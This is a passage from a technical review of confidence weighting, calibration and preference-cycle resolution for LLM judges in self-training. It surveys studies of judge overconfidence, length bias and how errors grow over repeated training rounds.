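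Overconfidence makes loss weights fail in a different way, by pushing the ratios between them towards 1. Only these ratios matter inside a cycle. Take the triangle with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and suppose overconfidence divides each stated chance of error by ten, which raises the confidences to 0.99, 0.98 and 0.96. Ranked pairs and the sum of log-odds still overrule the same label. But with these confidences as loss weights, the margins of the fitted scores shrink from 0.35, 0.14 and −0.49 to about 0.03, 0.01 and −0.03, and the preference for A over C falls from 62% to 51%. With weights of 2p − 1, it falls from 89% to 52%. Overconfidence has the opposite effect on a doubtful label that contradicts nothing. The label gets nearly full weight, so training raises its margin almost as fast as that of a clear preference.

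For soft labels, Qian and colleagues show that temperature scaling, which divides all log-odds by the same number, leaves the ranking unchanged if the probabilities already fit one set of Bradley-Terry scores. Labels in a cycle never fit one set of scores, so scaling can change their ranking. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.99, B beats C with 0.8 and C beats A with 0.55. Fitting scores to these labels gives the ranking A, B, C. Halving the log-odds changes the labels to 0.91, 0.67 and 0.53, and the fitted ranking becomes A, C, B. Choosing the ranking whose pairwise preferences have the largest total log-odds gives A, B, C both times.

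Qian and colleagues' results suggest that this matters in practice. They fitted scores to eight judges' comparisons of news summaries and checked the resulting rankings against human ones. For six of the judges, scores fitted to bare verdicts matched the human rankings better than scores fitted to probabilities, although for two of those six the difference was under half a point. They also pooled the judges, choosing a temperature for each judge and criterion to reduce its calibration error. Agreement with humans rose on four criteria and fell on four, even though they fitted the temperatures on the test data.

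### A bias tied to length

Some errors harm every method in the table. Suppose the true ranking is A, B, C, and C is the longest answer. The judge correctly prefers A to B with a confidence of 0.70 and B to C with 0.65. But it wrongly prefers C to A with 0.90, because C is far longer than A.

Ranked pairs keeps the 0.90 and 0.70 labels and overrules B over C, which gives C, A, B, with the worst answer first. Summing the log-odds gives the same order. The two loss-based methods, weighting by confidence and using soft labels, do even worse and give C, B, A, the reverse of the true order.

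Now suppose we check such length-driven verdicts against human labels and find that those with a confidence of 0.90 are right only 55% of the time. Replacing 0.90 with 0.55 makes C over A the weakest label, and all four methods then recover the true order, A, B, C. If the errors are independent, the probability of that order rises from 8% to 29%, which makes it the most probable ranking but still leaves a lot of doubt.

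An overall calibration check could miss this problem. For example, a judge might give 100 verdicts a confidence of 0.90. Length drives 20 of them, and 11 of those are right. Of the other 80, 79 are right. Since 90 of the 100 are right, the judge looks perfectly calibrated at 0.90, and a correction that depends only on the stated confidence would leave that confidence unchanged.

Preference cycles probably contain a higher share of length-driven errors than a random sample of pairs, because a wrong verdict based on length tends to contradict verdicts based on quality. Confidence weights must therefore be calibrated within the groups of pairs that conflict, such as pairs with a large difference in length, and not only on average.

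Summing log-odds already treats a conflict as evidence of an error, but it can't correct a confidence that was wrong for the whole group to begin with.

*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) defines a judge's bias for a group of pairs as the largest gap, across bands of confidence, between the judge's confidence and the human preference rate in that group. Multicalibration, which Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires this gap to be small for many groups at once. The 2026 paper includes a proof that overall calibration guarantees little about individual groups. For example, a judge that always reports 50% confidence in the first answer is calibrated overall if that answer wins half the time, even if it wins 80% of the time in one half of the pairs and 20% in the other.

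The paper's method learns a correction from human labels, using the judge's confidence and a numerical representation of how the two answers differ. Its central theorem bounds the bias that remains in a group. One term in the bound multiplies the part of the judge's error that the representation doesn't capture by the part of group membership that it doesn't capture, so the term is small if either part is small. The correction can therefore work without identifying the group, as long as the representation captures the pattern of the judge's errors.

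In tests on five preference datasets, this method reduced group calibration errors more than corrections based on confidence alone in all 14 combinations of dataset and bias. Adding information about which answer was longer reduced the remaining length-related error by another 32% on average. Accuracy was also an average of 4.6 points higher than the uncorrected judge's, because some corrected probabilities crossed 50% and reversed the verdict. The judge's own confidence can't reverse a verdict, because the judge always picks the answer it rates as more likely to be better, so its confidence in that choice is never below 50%.

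The correction needs human labels, which limits its use in self-training. The datasets had between 709 and 73,900 labelled pairs. A self-training loop may have a small seed set, such as Kim and colleagues' 2,000 pairs, but the guarantee is weaker for rare groups, which have few labels for estimating the error.

Removing the influence of length is not a safe substitute. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes an experiment by Bu and colleagues in which two ways of weakening the link between length and reward lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people prefer the longer answer. A useful group must therefore account for the prompt as well as the difference in length.

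Calibration can also vary from one prompt to another. For each of ten prompts, *InfAlign* (2024) compared a reward model's scores for 100 answers with the answers' ranks. Scores and ranks disagreed on most prompts, by different amounts. If a distortion affects every pair from one prompt in the same way and keeps their order, it doesn't change the result of ranked pairs, which only compares labels for the same prompt. It does affect loss weights, because they also determine how much each prompt counts relative to the others.

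### Why training on log loss should calibrate a scorer

There is a theoretical reason to expect calibrated confidence from a scorer trained on preferences. Suppose that in a certain kind of pair the first answer wins with frequency q, and the scorer gives it a probability p. The average log loss is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

The derivative of the expected log loss with respect to the reported confidence p is zero when p equals q, the fraction of labels that are correct, so reporting the true frequency gives the lowest loss. For example, if labels with 90% confidence are right 70% of the time, the average loss is 0.76. Reporting 70% instead would reduce it to 0.61.

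A scorer doesn't need to be very accurate for its confidence weights to be reliable. Błasiok and colleagues prove that a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no function applied to its output can lower the expected loss. Replacing a stated probability with the observed frequency lowers the loss whenever the two differ, and no replacement helps once they all match. They also prove that a predictor is close to calibrated whenever smooth corrections of its output would lower the loss only slightly.

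This could explain why large networks are often well calibrated. A few extra layers could apply such a correction, so thorough training should already have found it. Błasiok and colleagues present this as a heuristic, not a theorem about real training. *$L_2$-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (2025) proves a calibration guarantee for training with a penalty on large parameters.

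Log loss also rewards a scorer for being calibrated within groups of pairs, such as pairs whose answers differ in length, if the scorer can detect the difference and adjust its probability accordingly. But log loss only rewards agreement with the training labels. If those labels favour longer answers more than people do, a scorer that reproduces the bias has the lowest loss.

### Where the guarantee breaks down

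**Distribution shift.** The theory covers data like the training data, but self-training keeps producing new answers. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) tested a reward model on English summaries and on translations of them. On the translated summaries, accuracy fell from 72.3% to 65.7% and ECE rose from 14.5 to 20.0 points. Translating the source texts instead changed accuracy much less and slightly improved calibration.

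LeVine and colleagues also replaced, inserted or deleted random words in the summaries. With mild changes, accuracy fell faster than confidence, which made the model overconfident. With severe changes, confidence dropped too and calibration became very good. They tested only one reward model, and random word changes are a poor substitute for the changes that training produces. But self-training changes the answers and not the prompts, probably by a moderate amount each round, which resembles the case where calibration was worst.

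Distribution shift also limits methods that filter labels by confidence. Badshah and colleagues choose a threshold that keeps the error rate among accepted verdicts below a chosen limit. This guarantee assumes that new pairs come from the same distribution as the pairs used to set the threshold, but training on the accepted labels changes the distribution of new pairs. The guarantee also covers only the average error rate across all accepted verdicts, so the rate can still be high among verdicts driven by response length.

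Confidence weights from a Bradley-Terry scorer can be unreliable if the model's assumptions are wrong. The scorer computes each preference probability from the difference between two scores, so it may be unable to make the correction that would calibrate it. Suppose annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model but pick at random one time in five. If A is 2 points better than B, and B is 2 points better than C, the labels favour A over B and B over C 80% of the time, and A over C 89% of the time. The best Bradley-Terry fit to equal numbers of all three pairs gives 77% and 92%. It is underconfident on the two closer pairs and overconfident on A versus C, however much data it has.

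Błasiok and colleagues give a similar example with logistic regression. Two classes overlap in the middle of a range, and at either end the class is certain. The true probability is 50% throughout the overlap, but a logistic curve has to keep rising, so even the fit with the lowest loss is wrong there.

Calibration depends on the loss on new data, while training lowers the loss on the training pairs. Błasiok and colleagues point out that the two losses can diverge when a network fits a small dataset perfectly, as older image classifiers did. The same can happen when a DPO model is trained for several passes over pairs that each have one label. If training raises a typical margin from 1 to 4, confidence rises from 73% to 98%, whether or not the model has become better at telling which answer is right.

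Self-generated labels make this worse. A model that leans only slightly towards A still labels every such pair "A", so the labels contain no disagreement for the model to learn from log loss. Training can therefore calibrate the model to its own labels while making it overconfident about what people prefer.

Some training losses, such as IPO, stop the margins from growing. Afzali and colleagues describe IPO as a way to prevent overfitting. It penalizes the squared distance between a pair's log-probability margin and a fixed target. But the target is the same for a near-tie as for an obvious choice, so we can't tell from a margin that reaches it how likely the label is to be right.

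### What counts as correct when people disagree

Whether a judge is calibrated depends on what counts as a correct label. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B. If a label is correct when it matches a randomly chosen person's preference, the calibrated confidence in A is 60%. If it has to match the majority of a panel, the calibrated confidence depends on the panel's size. The majority favours A 65% of the time in a random panel of three people, and 98% of the time in a panel of 101. A judge that reports 60% on many such pairs is therefore calibrated to individual preferences but underconfident by 38 points when labels come from the larger panel.

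*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* uses the human preference rate as its standard for confidence, meaning the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers a given answer. By this standard, low confidence can mean either that the judge can't identify the better answer or that people disagree. A better judge would remove only the first kind of doubt. At p = 0.6, a weight of 2p − 1 gives 0.2 in both cases, although the label may be a mistake in the first and correctly match the majority's view in the second.

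The source of the labels also affects how accurate a judge can appear. After correction, the judge in *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* agreed with 93% of the labels in RewardBench, where each prompt comes with a chosen and a rejected answer. It agreed with only 68% of a set of votes by chatbot users. Some of the gap may come from real differences in taste, which no judge that sees only the two answers could predict.

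Averages over people can hide differences between groups, just as averages over pairs can. If half of users prefer A 90% of the time and the other half prefer it 30% of the time, a weight of 60% is calibrated for the whole population but wrong for both halves. With one label per pair and no record of who gave it, this population looks the same as one in which everyone prefers A 60% of the time.

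## How well confidence matches correctness in practice

Premise 2 is that the more confident of two conflicting labels is more often right. Researchers have mostly measured judges' confidence on ordinary pairs, not conflicting ones. On ordinary pairs, calibration is often poor, and discrimination ranges from none to moderate depending on how researchers obtain the confidence.

### Overconfidence on ordinary pairs

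Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested 14 models on JudgeBench, where the wrong answer in each pair contains only a subtle error. They measured confidence as a stated percentage, as the share of ten repeated votes that agreed and as a token probability. The last three columns give the ECE in percentage points:

| Judge | Accuracy | Stated percentage | Ten votes | Token probability |
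|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77.4% | 11.8 | 13.0 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.9% | 12.1 | 7.2 | 6.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3% | 18.0 | 34.5 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 26.4 | 34.9 | 34.5 |
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 39.3 | 47.1 | 45.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42.0% | 47.4 | 54.3 | 53.5 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20.3% | 74.2 | 68.9 | 64.6 |

More accurate judges were generally better calibrated. Self-training experiments have mostly used models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, which are closer to the bottom of this table than to the top.

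The lowest accuracies are odd because they are below the 50% expected from guessing. Perhaps the team counted a verdict as right only if the judge also gave it with the answers swapped, but the paper doesn't mention such a rule. If they did, the ECE exaggerates the overconfidence of a single label. Suppose Mistral-Nemo was right in both orders on 20% of pairs, wrong in both on 20%, and changed its verdict on the remaining 60%. A single verdict would then be right half the time on average. Its average stated confidence was about 94%, so it would be overconfident by 44 points instead of 74.

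Stated percentages were better calibrated than vote shares for GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, but worse for DeepSeek-R1 and two smaller models distilled from it. One possible reason is that the prompt asks for the choice before the explanation. A model that answers immediately tends to repeat its choice, and GPT-4.1's vote share averaged about 98%. DeepSeek-R1 reasons before it answers, so its reasoning and its choice can differ from run to run. When nearly every vote is unanimous, nearly every label gets the same weight, so the weights can't resolve a conflict.

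Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, compared stated and token probabilities on 490 pairs of answers to prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on chatbot answers. The main experiments use GPT-5 as the judge, but the judge is not identified in the appendix that reports this comparison. Landesberg uses the scores released with the data as reference labels and takes them as given.

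| Probability that A is better | Stated: average | Stated: A was better | Token: average | Token: A was better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 17% | 12% | 3% | 31% |
| 20–40% | 29% | 41% | 31% | 57% |
| 40–60% | 43% | 53% | 50% | 38% |
| 60–80% | 69% | 46% | 69% | 36% |
| 80–100% | 88% | 76% | 98% | 61% |

The gap between confidence and correctness, averaged equally across rows, is 12 points for stated probabilities and 27 for token probabilities. Most token probabilities fell in the first and last rows, where the judge was nearly certain but wrong on 31% and 39% of pairs, respectively.

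Errors of this size matter for methods that add up log-odds. A label with 98% stated confidence contributes 3.89 to the total, but if its accuracy is 61%, it should contribute only 0.45, so it counts almost nine times as much as it should. A label with 88% stated confidence contributes 1.99 when it should contribute 1.15.

Judges look better calibrated on less difficult material. Badshah and colleagues tested four open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on 2,000 pairs from each of three human-preference datasets. The ECE of token probabilities ranged from 9 to 24 points. Llama 3.1 70B was right on 80% of the Chatbot Arena pairs, with an ECE of 13.8 points. The similar Llama 3.3 70B was right just over half as often on the harder JudgeBench, with an ECE of 53.5 points. Confidence seems to fall much less than accuracy when pairs get harder. Even on human preferences, high confidence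 could be a poor guide to correctness. Qwen2.5-7B gave a token probability above 90% on 91% of pairs from MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, and a quarter of those judgments were wrong.

Preference training may be one cause of the overconfidence. In OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023), the model's ECE on multiple-choice exam questions rose from 0.7 points after pretraining to 7.4 after reinforcement learning. Katherine Tian and colleagues (2023) reported that when models trained with human feedback answered factual questions, the percentages they stated were often better calibrated than their token probabilities. Landesberg's results show the same difference for preference judgements. Neither 2023 test involved comparing answers, so both are only indirect evidence about how a round of self-training affects a judge.

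### Calibration of reward models

A separate reward model has the same problem of turning a score gap into a probability. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) evaluated a range of reward models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of answers to difficult prompts, and found that better-calibrated models were usually more accurate. Accuracy is therefore a useful first check on a scorer, but it doesn't replace measuring calibration.

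Thies and colleagues also prove that calibrated probabilities for whole rankings imply calibrated probabilities for parts of them, such as pairs, but not the reverse. Suppose the true ranking of three answers is A, B, C half the time and C, B, A the other half, and nothing in the prompt shows which. A scorer that gives all three answers the same score predicts 50% for each pair, which is calibrated. But under the usual extension of Bradley-Terry to rankings, it also gives B a one-in-three chance of being best, although B never is. A method that resolves cycles combines pairwise probabilities into a ranking, so it can be wrong about the ranking even when every pairwise probability is calibrated.

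None of these experiments measured the implicit rewards that CREAM and SPA use as confidence. Results for token probabilities don't establish how well those rewards match correctness, because the scale of an implicit reward depends on β and on how long training lasts.

### Whether confidence separates right labels from wrong ones

A badly calibrated judge could still satisfy premise 2 if its wrong labels had lower confidence than its right ones. Badshah and colleagues measured both properties on the same pairs. The ranges below cover all 12 combinations of judge and dataset:

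| Kind of confidence | ECE, in points | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | 5.9–21.3 | 0.45–0.50 |
| Token probability, one order | 9.2–23.9 | 0.66–0.80 |
| Agreement between verdicts in both orders | 8.2–20.4 | 0.66–0.77 |
| Token probability, averaged over both orders | 6.2–17.4 | 0.69–0.82 |

Stated percentages had the lowest ECE in 7 of the 12 combinations, but they were no better than chance at separating right labels from wrong ones. A team that chose its confidence measure by ECE would often pick one that can't resolve a conflict. Token probability averaged across orders had the highest AUROC in every combination, but it beat the probability from a single order by only 0.025 on average.

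Landesberg's judge did tend to be right more often when its stated probabilities were further from 50%. Its preferred answer was the better one in 88% of cases when it put the chance of A below 20%, and in 76% when it put it above 80%. Accuracy fell to 59% for probabilities from 20% to 40%, and to 46% for those from 60% to 80%. Badshah and colleagues' results may differ because they asked for confidence in a verdict, while Landesberg asked for the probability that A is better. If Landesberg's judge was GPT-5, it was also much stronger than their four models. Either way, a self-training team can't assume that its own model's percentages help predict which answers are better.

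Tian and colleagues' figures also show some discrimination. GPT-4.1 stated a confidence within 10 points of the end of the scale on 38% of pairs, and was right on 83% of them. From its overall accuracy, it must have been right on only 51% of the rest. Mistral-Nemo was this confident on 89% of pairs, but its accuracy on them was 20%, slightly lower than on the remaining pairs. (Two tables in the paper disagree about some models' scores, but not about these two.)

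Confidence derived from grading each answer separately did worse. Landesberg had GPT-5 grade four answers to each of 5,000 prompts on a scale of 0 to 100. GPT-5 used only about 20 different grades and gave both answers the same grade in 67% of pairs. The gap between the top two grades was zero on 99% of prompts, so it could hardly serve as a measure of confidence.

On 500 of these prompts, Landesberg also tried two less direct measures of uncertainty. One was the spread of five repeated grades, which tended to be slightly wider where the judge made fewer errors, the opposite of how a confidence weight should behave. The other was the width of an interval that the judge gave as 95% likely to contain the true score. The intervals contained it 74% of the time, and their width had a correlation of only 0.08 with whether the judge picked the wrong answer. Both measures were better at predicting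 how much quality a wrong choice would lose, which helps in deciding which prompts to send to a human but doesn't show which label is wrong.

### A guaranteed error rate from averaged orders

SCOPE, Badshah and colleagues' method, uses the averaged token probability to decide which labels to accept. It converts this probability to entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest at 50% and falls steadily on either side. Accepting labels with low entropy is therefore the same as accepting those with confidence above a threshold.

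SCOPE chooses its threshold using a set of pairs with human labels. It allows a threshold if the judge makes at most αn − 1 errors on the n pairs above it, where α is the maximum acceptable error rate. Subtracting 1 accounts for the worst case, in which the judge is wrong about the next pair. At α = 10%, SCOPE allows up to 19 errors among 200 accepted pairs. It then chooses the lowest allowed threshold, which accepts the most labels.

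This gives a guarantee that holds no matter how good or well calibrated the judge is, as long as new pairs come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. In tests at α = 10%, the average error rate was between 9.7% and 9.9% for every judge and dataset.

SCOPE meets its guarantee by rejecting many labels. On Chatbot Arena, it accepted 43% of Qwen2.5-7B's labels and 58% of Llama 3.1 70B's. With the error limit set at 5%, it accepted only 5% of Qwen2.5-7B's labels. The method needs access to token probabilities, and the judge must process every pair twice. The tests used 1,000 human-labelled pairs to set each threshold and excluded pairs that humans had called a tie.

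In a self-training loop, SCOPE would remove many contradictions without resolving them. Cycles occur mostly among answers of nearly equal quality, and dropping any one of a cycle's three labels breaks it. A cycle survives only if the judge was confident about all three labels, and SCOPE's guarantee is of little help in those cases because it applies to the average accepted label.

### Estimating reliability without human labels

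Qian and colleagues avoid human labels by comparing several judges. Their model, BT-σ, gives each answer a score s and each judge k a number σₖ:

P(judge k prefers A to B) = σ( (s(A) − s(B)) / σₖ )

The σ outside the brackets is the sigmoid function. A small σₖ means the judge's probabilities respond sharply to differences in quality, and a large one means they stay near 50% or contradict one another. The method fits the scores and σₖ values jointly to all the judges' probabilities, so sharper and more consistent judges have more influence on the ranking.

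BT-σ improves rankings slightly. With eight judges, its average rank correlation with human scores for news summaries was 0.505, compared with 0.494 for a Bradley-Terry model that treats the judges equally and 0.452 for averaging their probabilities. For dialogue replies, BT-σ raised the correlation from 0.585 to 0.598.

The estimated reliability 1/σₖ reflects consistency more than accuracy. On dialogue replies, it had a correlation of 0.93 with how free of cycles a judge's verdicts were, but only 0.67 with the judge's agreement with humans. On whether a summary is factually consistent with its article, the two correlations were 0.90 and 0.54. The correlations with human agreement are also very uncertain because there were only eight judges. The correlation of 0.72 that Qian and colleagues found for summaries overall has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.04 to 0.95.

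A self-training loop with a single judge can't use BT-σ, as Qian and colleagues point out, because multiplying σₖ and every score by the same number leaves all the probabilities unchanged. One could treat successive versions of the model as different judges, but BT-σ would then tend to overestimate the reliability of overconfident versions. Suppose two versions rank every pair the same way, and the later one's log-odds are three times as large. BT-σ fits this exactly by giving the later version a σₖ one third as large, which makes it count as three times as reliable, although its labels are no more accurate. A variant of BT-σ uses only the verdicts, not their probabilities, which would avoid this particular problem.

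BT-σ also assumes that all judges respond to the same underlying scores. *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where this assumption fails. A coding expert and two general judges compare a correct but terse answer with a polished one that contains a fatal bug. The expert prefers the correct answer 62% of the time, while each general judge prefers the buggy one 85% of the time. Pooling the three judges gives the correct answer a 31% chance of being preferred, and more comparisons only make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

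Their own model lets each judge differ systematically from the consensus, which reveals the disagreement. It needs several judges and repeated comparisons, and it still doesn't show whether the expert or the majority is right.

### Calibrating a whole panel

With some human labels, one can correct the panel's pooled probability directly. Li does this with beta calibration, which fits a three-parameter curve that maps the pooled probability to an observed frequency. Li recommends keeping every judge, including weak ones, and using calibration to determine their value. A judge that is right 30% of the time is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, if one knows to reverse its verdicts.

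Li also proves that adding a judge can never increase the expected log loss of an ideal calibrator, since the calibrator can ignore that judge's verdicts. Without calibration, however, using fewer judges worked better in the experiments. On JudgeBench, keeping only the best three of the 38 judges raised accuracy from 73.9% to 80.3% and cut the log loss from 1.22 to 0.50.

Li reports a log loss after calibration of 0.016 for the full panel and 0.019 for the best three judges. These values are too low to be a believable measure of the judges' confidence. A wrong verdict has a loss of at least 0.69, the loss from a 50% prediction, so an average of 0.016 allows errors on at most 2.3% of pairs. Refitting one pooled probability can hardly raise the panel's accuracy from 74% to 98%. Even a simple majority vote, which was right on 70% of pairs before calibration, reached a log loss of 0.023 afterward.

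One possible explanation is that nearly all pairs had the same correct label, for example because Li always coded the better answer as 1. The calibrator could then have got a low loss by predicting 1 every time. If so, the experiments don't show that a full panel is better, or that about 30 labels are enough to calibrate it. The theorem doesn't depend on the experiments, but it assumes an ideal calibrator, which a team with 30 labels doesn't have.

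### When the judge changes between rounds

SCOPE's threshold applies to one judge on one kind of pair. If only the judge changed, the team could compute a new threshold without more labelling by running the new judge on the old human-labelled pairs, as long as that judge hadn't trained on them. But each round of self-training also changes the answers, so restoring the guarantee would require human labels for pairs written by the current model. At 1,000 labels per round, three rounds would need 3,000, more than the 2,000 seed pairs SPA starts with.

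Li's calibration curve has the same limitation, because training can change both how often the judges are right and how often they make the same mistakes. The theorem about adding judges still holds, so an ideal calibrator could keep earlier versions of the model in the panel without harm. Those versions would help only to the extent that their verdicts add information to the latest version's.

BT-σ can be refitted after every round without human labels, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy and can't detect a bias that all versions of the model share.

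### From objective answers to open-ended preferences

JudgeBench is useful because its correct answers don't depend on anyone's taste. But a judge can fail there because it can't solve a mathematics problem, and that is weak evidence of how reliable its confidence is when it compares two cover letters. The large ECE values on JudgeBench are therefore not reliable estimates for general chat data. They are more relevant to self-training on mathematics and code, where fluent but wrong answers are common.

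On open-ended tasks, a high ECE can come from human disagreement as well as from overconfidence. Chatbot Arena's labels are individual votes, so a judge that is correctly confident about the majority's choice still looks overconfident when some voters disagree. This may account for part of the ECE that Badshah and colleagues measured.

A judge whose confidence matched the human preference rate would become less confident as people disagreed more. *Diverging Preferences* (2024), by Michael Zhang and colleagues, found that standard reward models did not reliably distinguish pairs on which annotators were unanimous from pairs on which a sizeable minority disagreed with the majority. Language models acting as judges also consistently picked a winner when people's preferences diverged.

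Training data with several human labels per pair could help. Halpern and colleagues (2025), cited by Thies and colleagues, train a group of reward functions so that the share of functions that score an answer higher matches the share of annotators who prefer it. Self-training, however, has no such labels for new answers.

Knowing which human comparisons are reliable may also matter less than expected. Li tested more than ten signals of reliability, such as the annotator's proficiency in English and the consistency of a pair's labels, on six sets of subjective preferences. Weighting comparisons by these signals made no meaningful difference on four of the datasets and made predictions worse on the other two, UltraFeedback and an early set of Chatbot Arena votes. The result shows that a reasonable-sounding weight can fail to help on open-ended preferences, but it doesn't rule out a benefit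 from confidence weights, because none of these signals was a judge's own confidence.

### Accuracy on the conflicting labels themselves

Badshah and colleagues' results indirectly test premise 2 on the simplest kind of conflict, an order flip, where the judge's verdict changes when the two responses swap places. Averaging the judge's two probabilities then selects the more confident verdict. Exactly one of the two verdicts matches the human label, so choosing an order at random would be right half the time on these pairs. When the verdicts agree, averaging doesn't change the verdict, so any gain in accuracy from averaging must come from the flipped pairs.

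The gain averaged 1.5 points over the 12 combinations, ranging from 0.1 to 5.0. If a fifth of the pairs flipped, the more confident verdict was right on about 57.5% of them, which is 7.5 points (1.5/0.2) above chance. The figure would be 65% if a tenth flipped and 55% if three tenths did. Premise 2 holds on these conflicts, but only modestly.

Results are similar when different models disagree. Tian and colleagues combined the verdicts of several judges on JudgeBench, and weighting the votes by stated confidence gave the same accuracy as a simple majority, 80.0%. A more elaborate weighting got six more of the 350 pairs right. The largest improvement came from having Qwen3-235B read the judges' explanations as well as their verdicts, which raised accuracy to 86.3%. But with GPT-4o in that role, accuracy fell to 49.7%, because it overruled the majority wrongly on 112 pairs and correctly on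 only 6.

None of these measurements covers cycles, but how well confidence separates right from wrong labels on ordinary pairs gives a rough idea of what to expect. In a cycle of three labels with one wrong, picking a label at random finds the error a third of the time. If the confidence scores of right and wrong labels follow normal distributions with equal variance and an AUROC of 0.74, which is typical of the averaged token probability, the least confident label would be the wrong one about 61% of the time.

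That figure is probably too optimistic, because an AUROC computed over many prompts can come entirely from differences between prompts. For example, a judge might give every label 90% confidence on easy prompts, where it is right 95% of the time, and 60% on hard prompts, where it is right 60% of the time. With equal numbers of each, its AUROC is 0.75. But the three labels in a cycle come from the same prompt and so have the same confidence, which means confidence is no better than chance at identifying the wrong one.

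Landesberg measured a milder version of this effect for GPT-5's grades. The grades correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 across all answers but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. The near-equal answers that tend to produce cycles are also the hardest to judge. When GPT-5 directly compared pairs it had graded as ties, it picked the better answer 94% of the time when the reference scores were furthest apart, but only 66% of the time when they were closest.

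Qian and colleagues' data would allow a direct test of how often the least confident label in a cycle is the wrong one. The data include eight judges' probabilities for every pair among 16 summaries of each article, along with human scores for all the summaries, so each of these labels could be checked against the human scores.

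## Why repeated self-training can enlarge errors

Weights that are reliable in the first round can become unreliable later, because each new round's judge is the model trained on the previous round's labels. The case for confidence weights assumes that this doesn't happen (premise 4). Some proofs show that self-training removes errors and others show that it makes them grow, and much depends on whether the errors are scattered or share a cause.

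### What makes the model change at all

As the SPA example showed, a model learns nothing from a soft label that equals its own probability for the pair, provided that the reference model stays the same. The slope of the loss with respect to the margin m is σ(m) − q, where q is the soft label, and the two terms cancel. The gradient for any parameter θ is

(σ(m) − q) · ∂m/∂θ

so it is zero as well. If every pair has such a label, training leaves the model exactly as it was.

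The model learns only if some labels differ from its current probabilities. Self-training usually creates this difference by sharpening the probabilities, which means moving them away from 50%. A hard label is the extreme case, since it turns 60% into 100%. Training on other pairs can still shift the margin of a pair with an unsharpened label, but that pair's own loss then pulls the margin back towards its old value.

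Labels can also differ from the margin because they come from another kind of judgement. In Yuan and colleagues' loop, the model grades answers to produce the label, while DPO changes how probable each answer is. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that a model's grades and its implicit rewards disagreed on about half of the pairs. Training on even unsharpened grades would therefore change what such a model writes, but nothing in the loop corrects the grades.

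Image classification ran into the problem of weak soft labels earlier. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, trained networks on their own predicted probabilities. They had to add a term to the loss that rewards low entropy, because the network could otherwise get stuck for lack of guidance. With two classes, the slope of the entropy H is

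dH/dm = −m · p(1 − p)

Lowering the entropy therefore raises a positive margin and lowers a negative one, strengthening the model's existing preference. SCIR, the method of Zhou and colleagues, uses the same kind of term in self-rewarding. When the preference probability from either the grades or the implicit rewards is confident enough for a pair, it becomes the target for the other. The entropy term prevents the two from agreeing by assigning 50% to every pair.

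Hard labels don't guarantee a useful change either. In *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) show that a linear classifier without regularization can fit its own labels perfectly by multiplying all its weights by a large number. This raises its confidence without changing its predictions. The same can happen with DPO when the labels come from implicit rewards. If a model raises the ratio π/π_ref to the power k and rescales the probabilities, every margin grows by a factor of k. As k grows, the loss on the model's own labels approaches zero, although the labels stay the same. Wang and colleagues prove that their loop of labelling and learning converges, but the labels it converges to may still be wrong.

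### How a wrong label strengthens itself

A simple recursion with invented numbers illustrates the feedback. Suppose the model wrongly prefers B to A with log-odds of 0.4, or a confidence p of about 60%. In each round it labels the pair "B", gives it a weight of 2p − 1 using its current confidence, and trains on it, which adds 2(2p − 1) to the log-odds. It is plausible that this increase depends only on the weight if the reference model is updated every round, because the DPO margin then restarts from zero and the slope of the loss doesn't shrink as confidence grows.

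| | Log-odds | Confidence in the wrong label | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 60% | 0.20 |
| After round 1 | 0.79 | 69% | 0.38 |
| After round 2 | 1.55 | 82% | 0.65 |
| After round 3 | 2.85 | 95% | 0.89 |

After two rounds, the error would pass a filter that accepts labels above 80%. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the label is right, so a correct label that starts at 60% gains confidence at the same rate. If the judge was calibrated at the start, 60 out of 100 such labels were right. After three rounds, its confidence in all 100 is 95%, but still only 60 are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy has grown from zero to 35 points, although none of the judge's verdicts have changed.

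The weight slows the growth of the error. Without it, the same step size would add 2 to the log-odds in every round, and confidence would go from 60% to 92% to 99%. But the weight slows the error less as confidence rises. Near 50%, 2(2p − 1) is almost equal to the log-odds, so the log-odds roughly double each round. Even if confidence in a wrong label starts at 52.5%, it passes 80% after four rounds.

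If every label goes through the recursion, the labels stay in the same order, so ranked pairs is unaffected, but the ratios between their loss weights shrink. A label with 90% confidence starts with about four times the weight of one with 60% confidence, but has only 1.12 times the weight after three rounds.

Resolving a contradiction can even remove the evidence of an error. Suppose a cycle contains one wrong label with high confidence, and the method overrules a correct label instead. The model then trains on a consistent but false ranking, and if it learns this ranking well, the cycle is gone in the next round. A falling rate of contradictions, such as the one Zhang and colleagues reported for ContraSolver, can therefore occur while errors become permanent.

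### Confirmation bias

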